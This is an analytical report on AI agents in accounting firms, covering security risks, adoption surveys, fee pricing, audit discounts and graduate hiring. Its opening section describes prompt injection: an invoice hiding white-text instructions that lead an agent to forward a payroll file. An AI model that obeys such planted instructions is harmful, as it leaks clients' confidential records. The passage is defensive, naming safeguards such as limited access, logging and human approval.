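To do these jobs, an agent needs much of a bookkeeper's access. Suppose the pump maker uses a small practice for its bookkeeping, and a bookkeeper there installs OpenClaw on a laptop. To match supplier invoices to payments, the agent needs the office inbox, the client's folder and a login to the accounting software. The bookkeeper may connect them in an afternoon without telling the owner. The agent can then read the records of every client whose files that bookkeeper can open.

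A stranger then emails the practice an invoice containing an instruction, in tiny white type, to forward the payroll file to another address. A person would not see the instruction, but the agent reads all the text in the document and may follow it. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and Bacudo notes that it is a concern for both OpenClaw and Cowork.

Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* explains why the danger is hard to remove. The agent reads material from strangers while it has access to sensitive systems, and over time it stores confidential information in its memory. Anyone who can send it a message effectively gets the same permissions as the agent. A strong password or a second login step doesn't help, because the bookkeeper has already logged the agent in.

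An agent can also do damage without an attacker. It might overwrite a ledger while trying to tidy it, or follow a badly written skill that somebody downloaded. If the owner doesn't know the agent exists, nobody will look for its mistakes.

Cowork starts with narrower access, because it works on folders the user chooses. But it sends material to a model in the cloud, and the user can extend its access. Anthropic's *Claude for Small Business* lists connections to QuickBooks for payroll planning and the monthly close, to PayPal for invoices and refunds, and to Docusign for sending contracts. An error can do more damage before anyone notices it if an accountant has turned on more of these connections.

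Banning such tools has limited effect. *OpenClaw the AI agent that outran every security playbook* (2026), by the IT supplier Sentinel, notes that companies already had rules against unauthorised software when their staff installed OpenClaw. It advises companies to explain the danger, make it safe for employees to admit using the tool, and watch for unusual activity, such as a work account becoming active from a home connection at 3 a.m. Woodard Report's *Accounting firms should prepare for AI-related cybersecurity threats* advises accountants to give each agent only the access its job requires and to add AI to the firm's written security plan.

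Bacudo describes other precautions firms have adopted, such as logging the agent's actions, requiring a person to approve important ones and letting the agent work only on copies of the data. In the pump maker's case, an agent with a copy of one client's invoices and no access to email could still match the payments, but it would have no payroll file and no way to send one.

Sophos and Sentinel both sell security services and write about businesses in general, so their warnings don't show how often accounting firms have had such a breach.

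### Heavy users and light users

It is hard to tell from surveys how many accounting firms use AI, because the results depend heavily on what is asked. In a 2025 survey by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI software to accountants, 21% of tax firms said they already used generative AI, and a quarter had no plans to, down from 49% a year earlier. MY-CPE's *Why 84% of CPA and accounting firms use AI* cites another 2025 report in which 84% of US firms used AI at least occasionally. MY-CPE, a training company, criticizes this figure because it counts a firm that drafts an occasional email with AI the same as one that runs agents in its main tax work.

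Later surveys suggest wide interest but limited use. In February 2026 the research company IDC surveyed 1,005 audit and accounting professionals in six countries, and Caseware, which sells audit software, publicised the results. BriefGlance's *Two-Thirds of Audit Professionals Embed AI, but Demand Human Oversight*, an automated summary and so a weak source, reports that 66% said their firm had AI in its strategy or in pilots. That figure combines firms testing AI with firms that only have it in their strategy. In another survey, by Accounting Today and its parent company Arizent, more than half of firms called their adoption of AI and similar technologies "cautious" or "minimal", according to Accounting Today's *AI is the skill of the future, not the present*.

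AI use is growing quickly in some areas, including tax research. Accounting Today's *Tax research AI usage doubles, more considering alternative billing* covers a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US accountants. The survey included firms of all sizes, but only people who do tax research at least a few times a year, so it provides little evidence about auditors.

By August, the profession was separating into heavy and light users of AI, though possibly not for long, according to Gaetano (2026) in *Firms, accountants divided on AI but perhaps not for long*. Experts interviewed for Accounting Today's *Tech spending outpaces people spending as firms adopt AI* also saw firms that had invested heavily in AI separating from the rest. Individual firms are split too, as KPMG found when it studied its back-office staff.

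*AI Use in Accounting Firms Surges 78%* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports on a November survey. The 78% is a rate of growth, which could mean a rise from 10% of firms to 18% or from 50% to 89%. Revenue per employee was 39% higher among active users of AI, but AI may not be the reason, since firms that already earn more can more easily afford it. *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes a study by Stanford and MIT researchers in which accountants who used generative AI moved about 8.5% of their time, or three and a half hours a week, from data entry to more valuable work. That gain could explain only a small part of the 39% difference.

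O'Bannon also reports that 63% of the firms using AI had no formal security or usage policy. A bookkeeper who installs OpenClaw at one of those firms may not be breaking any rule.

These results don't separate small firms from large ones, so they can't show that small firms are ahead. Thomson Reuters thought in 2025 that the Big Four had led adoption.

### What each kind of firm could lose

People usually explain the Big Four's supposed caution by saying that these firms have more to lose. The table compares them with the newer adopters on five kinds of exposure.

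| | Big Four | Mid-sized networks | Investor-backed groups | Small practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed-company audits | Most of the largest companies | Some, usually smaller companies | Few or none; Crete's agent prepares tax returns | Usually none |
| Regulators | Audit and tax authorities in most countries | Similar, with fewer large audits to inspect | Mainly those of one country | Mainly local licensing and tax authorities |
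| Existing systems | Large global platforms | Often separate tools, as at Grant Thornton before gtap | Whatever each local firm already used | Mostly bought software |
| Owners | Partners of each national firm | Partners, sometimes with private equity | Investors and local partners | The people who work there |
| One serious failure | Can harm many investors and the brand worldwide | Can do the same on a smaller scale | Can spread a tax error across the group | Can close the firm |

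Listed-company audits have the clearest effect on adoption, though they affect which work a firm starts with more than how early it starts. Grant Thornton did not use its new platform for these audits for a year, and Crete does not use its agent for them at all. But the Big Four, which audit the most listed companies, had agents in their audits before most of their smaller rivals.

The number of regulators matters most when one tool has to serve many countries. PwC has to consider local rules wherever it releases its audit platform, but Crete could design Tax AI for US returns alone and change it during the tax season. The agent would probably have improved more slowly if a dozen national firms had needed to approve every update.

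Existing systems are expensive to change, but they can also speed up adoption. EY could give its auditors agents quickly because the auditors already worked in Canvas. Grant Thornton first had to replace its collection of separate tools. A small practice has little to replace, but it also has no central store of clean data for an agent to use.

Ownership affects how long a firm can wait for a return. Partners who spend on AI give up some of this year's profit, while an investor can accept losses for a while in the hope of selling a more valuable business. But investors may also push for quick results, as Modus's growth forecast suggests. And the partner-owned Big Four have spent billions too, so partners are evidently willing to make such investments.

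The harm from a failure is harder to compare between large and small firms. Deloitte's refund in Australia, about US$63,000, was trivial for a firm its size. The same sum could be a year's pay for one employee at a six-person practice, and a leak of every client's tax records could put the practice out of business. In proportion to their size, the smallest firms may have the most to lose, which is the opposite of what the usual explanation assumes. They may take the risk anyway because the benefit is immediate and they have no security specialist to warn them. However, a large firm's mistake can affect far more people who never chose the firm or its tools.

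### The Big Four had money and a head start

There is a good case that, contrary to the common view, firms outside the Big Four have adopted AI later than the Big Four. KPMG began giving its auditors Copilot in April 2024. In May 2025, the US firm Crowe made ChatGPT Enterprise available to all its professionals and described itself as one of very few accounting firms to offer AI on that scale (Crowe, 2025). In 2026, Grant Thornton UK announced in *Grant Thornton launches GT Augment across its UK workforce this summer* that all partners and staff would get Claude between June and August. The firm claimed to be among the first major UK firms to do so, but Deloitte had announced Claude for its whole network in October 2025.

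The gap is larger for audit agents. In April 2025, KPMG announced agents that test expenses, nine months before RSM's auditors received an assistant to search their manuals. When KPMG launched agents that direct other agents, Grant Thornton still described much of that capability as a future stage of gtap.

Money explains some of this, but less than the totals suggest. EY spends more than $1 billion a year on developing AI products, or roughly $2,500 for each of its 400,000 people. CPA Practice Advisor's *Grant Thornton Advisors to Sink $1 Billion Over Three Years on AI* describes a much smaller yearly total, but about $25,000 for each of the 13,500 people who were to receive Copilot. The two firms may count different things as AI spending, so the tenfold difference is only a rough guide. Total spending matters more than spending per person for building an audit platform, because the platform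 costs much the same whether 10,000 or 100,000 auditors use it.

Some mid-sized firms spend far less. Moore Kingston Smith in the UK developed its own generative AI platform, AssureRight. ICAEW reports that Becky Shields, the firm's head of digital transformation, put the cost at "pennies in the pound" compared with other kinds of technology. Firms can also buy agents ready-made. Fortune (2026) reported that half of the 100 largest US accounting firms used Fieldguide's software, though some used its agents much more than others. KPMG, one of the Big Four, is also a customer.

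That leaves bookkeeping and simple tax work as the best evidence for the common view. Bacudo found that individual practitioners and smaller firms had led much of the experimenting with OpenClaw and Cowork, while larger firms kept to controlled pilots. Even there, the evidence is mostly shared demonstrations, which show what an enthusiast can do, and many other small firms have hardly begun.

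## Fees, hiring and the clients' demand for savings

When an AI agent halves the hours a job takes, an accounting firm can make more profit if it charges a fixed fee, but can lose half its income from that job if it bills by the hour. Accounting firms are spending heavily on agents while their clients ask for a share of the savings. How firms and clients divide those savings affects how fast the firms adopt agents and how many juniors they hire.

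### One tax report, charged in two ways

Sergio de la Fe, a partner at RSM US, described the pricing problem in Bloomberg Government's *AI Efficiency Gains Push Accounting Firms to Reimagine Pricing* (2026). A report that takes tax advisers 20 hours might take 10 with generative AI, including the time to check the output. De la Fe asked whether the difference was "all margin for me" or entirely a price cut for the client.

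Suppose the pump maker orders such a report. The firm charges $170 an hour, the median rate in the American Institute of CPAs' 2025 survey of mostly small US firms. The other figures are invented. An hour of staff time costs the firm $100, and the agent adds $200 per report for running costs and a share of its development.

| How the firm works and charges | Client pays | Staff cost | AI cost | Profit |
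|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours by hand, hourly or fixed fee | $3,400 | $2,000 | $0 | $1,400 |
| Agent plus 10 hours, hourly fee | $1,700 | $1,000 | $200 | $500 |
| Agent plus 10 hours, same fixed fee | $3,400 | $1,000 | $200 | $2,200 |
| Agent plus 10 hours, fixed fee cut by 30% | $2,380 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,180 |

Under the hourly fee, the client's bill halves and the firm's profit falls by almost two-thirds. The firm could spend the ten spare hours on a second report, but its profit on the two together would be only $1,000. To make its original $1,400 profit from the same 20 hours of staff time, it would have to raise its hourly rate to $190.

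Under a fixed fee, the agent raises the profit by more than half. The firm can share some of this gain with the client, but if it cuts the fee by more than about 24%, it earns less than it did when it prepared the report by hand.

The table's profit figures also hold only if the firm stops paying for the hours it saves. Salaried juniors cost the same whether they are busy or not. If they have no other work to fill the ten hours, the profit under the unchanged fixed fee is only $1,200, less than before the firm had the agent. To gain from agents, a firm therefore has to find more work for its staff or employ fewer of them.

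Competition can push a firm to adopt agents even when its profit ends up lower than before. If a rival offers the report for $2,400 and the firm has to match that price, it earns $400 doing the work by hand or $1,200 using an agent. Both are less than the original $1,400, but the firm can no longer keep that profit by refusing to use the agent.

Hourly billing can also discourage staff from using the tools. Kelly Fisher of Wipfli, another US firm, expects conflict if firms encourage employees to use AI but still judge them on the measures of a decade ago. An adviser who finishes a job in 10 hours bills half as much as a colleague who takes 20. Wipfli is starting to measure client satisfaction and how long work takes.

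### What the client can see

In Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, two economists argue that the best kind of fee depends on how well the client can observe the cost of the work and its results. Their model gives a simple rule for how much of the fee should depend on each:

weight on results ÷ weight on inputs = noise in the cost signal ÷ noise in the results signal

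Inputs are measures such as hours worked. Noise is the variance in a signal that is unrelated to the consultant's effort. If the cost signal is four times as noisy as the results, the fee should depend four times as much on results as on cost. If both are very noisy, a flat retainer works better, because a variable fee would add risk without rewarding effort.

When consultants use AI in their own offices, their costs become harder for clients to see. A client that makes pumps gets the same report whether it took consultants 20 hours or 10 hours with an agent's help. An agent that runs in the client's own systems makes results easier to measure, since it can record every invoice it handles. But those records can't show whether profits rose because of the agent or because pump prices went up. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos therefore expect many contracts to keep combining different kinds of fees.

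The economists compared the model with publicly known contracts but did not test it statistically. The Stanford lab where Brynjolfsson works has received a gift from the consulting firm Accenture, though they say it was not for this research.

Independence rules forbid audit fees that depend on the outcome. Audit firms usually agree on a fee in advance, based largely on the hours they expect the work to take. The client then has to guess how many of those hours an AI agent has saved.

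### KPMG asks its own auditor for a discount

Grant Thornton UK audits KPMG International, the organisation that coordinates KPMG's national firms. According to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026), a *Financial Times* report based on people familiar with the talks, KPMG told Grant Thornton in 2025 to pass on its savings from AI and threatened to find another auditor if it did not get a significant fee cut.

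KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton knew them well enough to work faster. KPMG's accounts show that the fee fell 14% in dollars, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025, although KPMG would have paid in sterling. Neither firm confirmed what was said in the talks, and the accounts don't show how much of the cut was due to AI.

Since the dispute became public, KPMG has stressed that although AI can create efficiencies, building and running the systems adds costs, and that the main benefit in audit will probably be better quality. This is compatible with what it reportedly told Grant Thornton. In the pump maker's report, for example, the agent costs $200 and still makes the work cheaper, and the firm would make more profit than when the work was done by hand, even after a 14% cut in the fixed fee.

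KPMG's own audit clients can now make the same argument, and they can cite KPMG's announcements of agents that test expenses and coordinate one another. KPMG's US audit business brought in nearly $4 billion in the 2025 financial year, so a 14% cut for every client would cost it more than $500 million a year. A cut that broad is unlikely, because most clients have more complicated accounts than KPMG International, and changing auditors is a lot of work.

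The most recent surveys show little sign of falling audit fees. Ideagen Audit Analytics, which tracks company disclosures, found that average fees had risen in all but one of the European countries it surveyed in 2025. In *Audit Fees Hold Firm, Relationships Are Evolving*, the US finance executives' research group FERF put the median fee at S&P 500 companies at $7.96 million for the 2024 financial year and called fees relatively steady. But these fees were mostly for audits done before the Big Four had audit agents.

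Even so, 35% of accounting firms in a poll covered by Accounting Today's *AI driving firms, clients to revisit pricing models* said clients had questioned their pricing because of AI. At least one company in the FERF survey got its fee cut by 25% to 30% by inviting competing bids, and then kept its auditor. FERF did not link that cut to AI, but it shows how much room there can be to lower a fee.

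By contrast, in a survey of 210 US finance leaders by BDO, which sells audits, 97% said they would pay more for an auditor that uses advanced technology, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AI and the audit*. Their answers did not commit them to paying more, so the fees that companies disclose are better evidence.

### Consulting clients can do the work themselves

Companies need outside auditors but can do without consultants. *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients*, another *Financial Times* report, published in *The Irish Times* in 2026, describes large companies that want fewer consultants or better terms from them. Bayer, the German drugmaker, has 30 AI agents supporting coding and testing in a six-year software overhaul and wants "significantly fewer consultants" on the project. Bristol Myers Squibb, a US drugmaker, is pressing its advisers to lower their prices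 or accept fixed or performance-related fees.

Greg Meyers, the company's technology chief, doesn't mind if consultants earn higher margins from AI as long as the company gets some of the savings. "It has never been easier to take that work in-house," he said. If clients can do that, the adviser in the pump maker's example has to choose between $1,180 of profit and nothing, instead of between $2,200 and $1,180.

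Some of the savings are already large. UniCredit, an Italian bank, spent 24% less on external consultants in the first half of the year, and France's Société Générale spent 9% less, though neither figure separates AI from ordinary cost-cutting. The effect of AI is clearer at Germany's Commerzbank, which says AI can now analyse old software in days, work that could take outside suppliers months.

The consulting market as a whole is still growing. Source Global, a research company, expects clients to spend $420 billion on technology consultants in 2026, up 8%. About $236 billion of this is for installing systems, the work that agents threaten most. The share of clients who planned to use the Big Four more over the next year fell from 80% to 55%. That is still a majority, so the firms are losing some bargaining power well before most of their customers leave.

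### The firms sell what they adopt

The Big Four also earn money by installing AI for clients, so they can recover part of what they spend on it. Many large companies have yet to buy much AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score companies' annual filings and found that 21% of S&P 500 companies used AI in production or had integrated it deeply in 2025. Most of those were technology companies.

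Managed services could bring in more money. Under these contracts, which usually last several years, a firm runs part of a client's back office, such as its tax department or its checks for money laundering. PwC wants them to bring in 20% to 25% of its global advisory revenue, and KPMG's target is 15% to 20% of its US consulting fees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Embrace AI to Revamp Corporate Service Offerings* (2026). None of the four publishes its current revenue from them.

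This work used to need many people and made thin profits. Suppose the pump maker pays a firm $1 million a year for five years to process its invoices. If agents let the firm cut its team from eight people to five in the second year, it keeps the savings until the contract comes up for renewal. It can also spread the cost of developing the agents by using them for other clients. A firm with many such contracts has a strong reason to adopt agents quickly, but a firm that bills by the hour has a reason to wait.

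Accenture has gone further in this direction. The Chinese outlet Jiemian News (2026) reported that Accenture earned $37.3 billion from managed services in its 2026 financial year and $36.9 billion from consulting, which had been well ahead four years earlier. More than 65% of Accenture's new contracts were for fixed-price work, including some that pay by results. EY has a similar idea, which its executive Tushar Sharma calls "service-as-a-software", according to the Miami Herald.

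But clients can demand savings here too. Jiemian News also cited figures from the research company ISG on large technology contracts in the second quarter of 2026. The value of managed services contracts grew by only 2.7% worldwide and fell by 12% in the US, partly because AI reduced the labour that clients were paying for. These contracts differ from an agreement for KPMG to run a client's tax department, but a client renewing such an agreement will probably also ask how many people the work still needs.

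Because the firms sell AI, they have a reason to announce their own rollouts early and as flatteringly as possible. A firm that has given Claude or Copilot to all its staff can cite itself to clients as proof that the technology works, even if it has published only the number of people with access. Claiming to save time is more awkward, because it attracts consulting clients but gives audit clients grounds to ask for a discount. Dan Priest, PwC's AI leader, has said that clients hear the firm describe its efficiencies and want a share. The firms therefore have reason to talk about speed when they sell AI and about quality when they discuss audit fees, as KPMG did.

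### Fewer juniors, but not only because of AI

The Big Four's UK firms cut their intakes of graduates and school leavers sharply after 2023. The table combines figures from HRreview's *Big Four accounting firms slash graduate hiring* with hiring plans from ICAEW's *Why we still need junior accountants in the age of AI* (2026). PwC's 2026 figure is the number it hired.

| Firm | Intake after the first cuts | Change in a year | 2026 |
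|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | 942 | −33% | At least 1,000 planned |
| Deloitte | 1,400 | −18% | At least 1,000 planned |
| EY | 1,600 | −11% | 1,600 planned |
| PwC | 1,500 | −6% | About 1,300 hired |

Agents can't explain much of the first round of hiring cuts. KPMG made the deepest cut, from 1,399 recruits in 2023, and had no agents in production as late as the end of 2024. AI assistants may have contributed, as may expectations of what agents would soon do. But a firm that expects less work will hire fewer people even without AI.

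PwC's UK chief executive, Marco Amitrano, blames the economy for the slowdown in graduate hiring. *PwC chief* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he said graduate hiring across professional services would "push back up" and rejected the idea that AI would reduce it. The recovery is still a forecast. PwC's intake was about the same as the year before, and the firm had not settled next year's number. In March, Amitrano had also predicted an increase, according to *PwC to Boost Graduate Recruitment After Recent Hiring Slowdown* (SightsIn Plus, 2026).

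PwC's US firm gives a different account. Fortune (2025) reported that internal documents obtained by Business Insider showed plans to cut entry-level hiring by almost a third over three years. In The Next Web's *PwC is hiring fewer consultants and accountants*, US chief executive Paul Griggs said the firm had hired fewer people for those jobs than two years before and expected this to continue as it recruited more engineers and data scientists. Griggs also called its pipeline of new business the strongest in its history. If so, weak demand does not explain the US cuts well.

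The effect of offshoring on hiring is hard to separate from that of AI, because both remove the same routine tasks from offices in London or New York. People Matters' *Big Four cut entry-level jobs amid AI and cost pressures* lists offshoring among the reasons for the firms' smaller entry-level intakes. At EY, the group that includes its shared delivery centres accounted for roughly half of the firm's net staff growth in the year to June 2025. So some junior work has probably moved to another country rather than to an AI agent, though it may be easier to automate once one centre does it for many clients.

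Low staff turnover also reduces hiring. The firms recruit large groups each year because they expect many people to leave after qualifying. When other employers are hiring less, fewer leave, and the firms need fewer replacements even if their workload stays the same. *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that both AI and the weak economy are slowing these departures.

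### KPMG cuts its audit partners

In April 2026 KPMG told its US audit partners that it would cut their number by about 10%, or around 100 people according to Quartz (2026). The firm said it wanted to match the "size, shape and skills" of its team to "the power of our audit platform", according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Cut 10% of US Audit Partners to Reshape Practice* (2026).

The mention of the platform suggests a link to AI, but there are other explanations. KPMG had more audit partners than its rivals, according to a person familiar with its thinking, and had spent several years trying to persuade some to retire early. Quartz also points to heavy hiring during the pandemic and too few people leaving since. Weak demand for audits is unlikely to be the cause, because KPMG's US audit business was growing and had gained more listed clients than its competitors over two years.

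KPMG had already cut 195 US audit jobs the previous autumn, citing low turnover, and in March 2026 it warned nearly 600 UK audit staff that their jobs were at risk. A week after the partner cuts, it announced that it would cut about 400 US consulting jobs, roughly 4% of that business. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Cuts 400 Consulting Jobs, Phases Out Federal Auditing* (2026) attributes those cuts partly to weaker demand for help with regulation, which has little to do with agents.

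None of the four firms has published how many hours juniors in each country spend on a typical audit, the figure that would best separate these causes. If agents are replacing juniors, those hours should fall without rising at the delivery centres. If firms are offshoring the work, the hours should move abroad. In a weak economy, firms would have fewer projects but spend about the same hours on each.

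### Where the reviewers will come from

As agents take over routine checks, juniors lose the practice that used to prepare them to review others' work. The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *AI Quietly Rewrites Professional Services Firms’ Talent Model* argues that repetition built juniors' judgement and that training courses alone won't replace it.

Hiring fewer juniors makes the problem worse. If a firm used to hire 100 juniors and 20 stayed long enough to become managers, hiring 60 will give it only 12 unless a larger share stays. It may need more than 20 if agents produce more workpapers for people to check. Many firms stopped taking apprentices after the 2008 financial crisis and were short of managers about five years later, according to a first-hand account given to the workplace consultant Jess Larsen. *AI Is Upending How Consulting Firms Hire Talent* (Tarki and Raczynski, 2026)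 describes a similar risk to the supply of partners.

The firms know about this. In The Irish Times' *PwC UK applications jump 35% in graduate jobs drought* (2026), a PwC executive considered the skills managers would need in three to five years and asked, "How will we have trained those?" All four firms have recently changed their graduate training or are doing so now.

Deloitte has published the most detailed training plan. From September 2026, audit trainees in England and Wales take 12 of their 14 professional exams in the first year, according to ICAEW's *How Deloitte is reshaping its audit training for the AI age* (2026). They also work through simulated audits, in which a trainee might reconcile a company's cash by hand and then review a reconciliation that an AI tool produced. In the second year, trainees join real audits and follow them from start to finish.

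KPMG's US head of tax, Rema Serafi, told Fortune (2026) that the firm had used AI to simulate what might have taken a professional four years to learn. KPMG has not shown that people trained this way perform as well as those with four years' experience, and it plans to offer the same simulations to clients, so the claim is also advertising. Bloomberg Law's *Big Four Firms Pivot, Adapt Workforce Strategies for AI Era* (2026) reports that PwC's US firm has tried to balance skill with AI and critical thinking in its new programme. EY is also using realistic audit scenarios, as described earlier.

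Simulations have an advantage over ordinary work because the trainer has planted the errors and can explain them the same afternoon. On a real audit, a junior who misses the pump maker's January shipping date may never find out. But trainers can only plant mistakes they have thought of, and trainees may be more alert in an exercise than on a real audit. A firm could test whether the training works by slipping known errors into agents' workpapers and comparing how many each group of reviewers catches.

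It will take years to find out whether the firms are training enough good reviewers. Deloitte's first trainees on the new programme will finish in 2029, a year after the target date that both EY and PwC Australia have set for their audit platforms. The people who check the agents in those first years will mostly have learned to audit by hand. Any shortage would appear only later, when today's smaller intakes should be supplying the managers and some of the partners who saved money by hiring fewer juniors will have retired.
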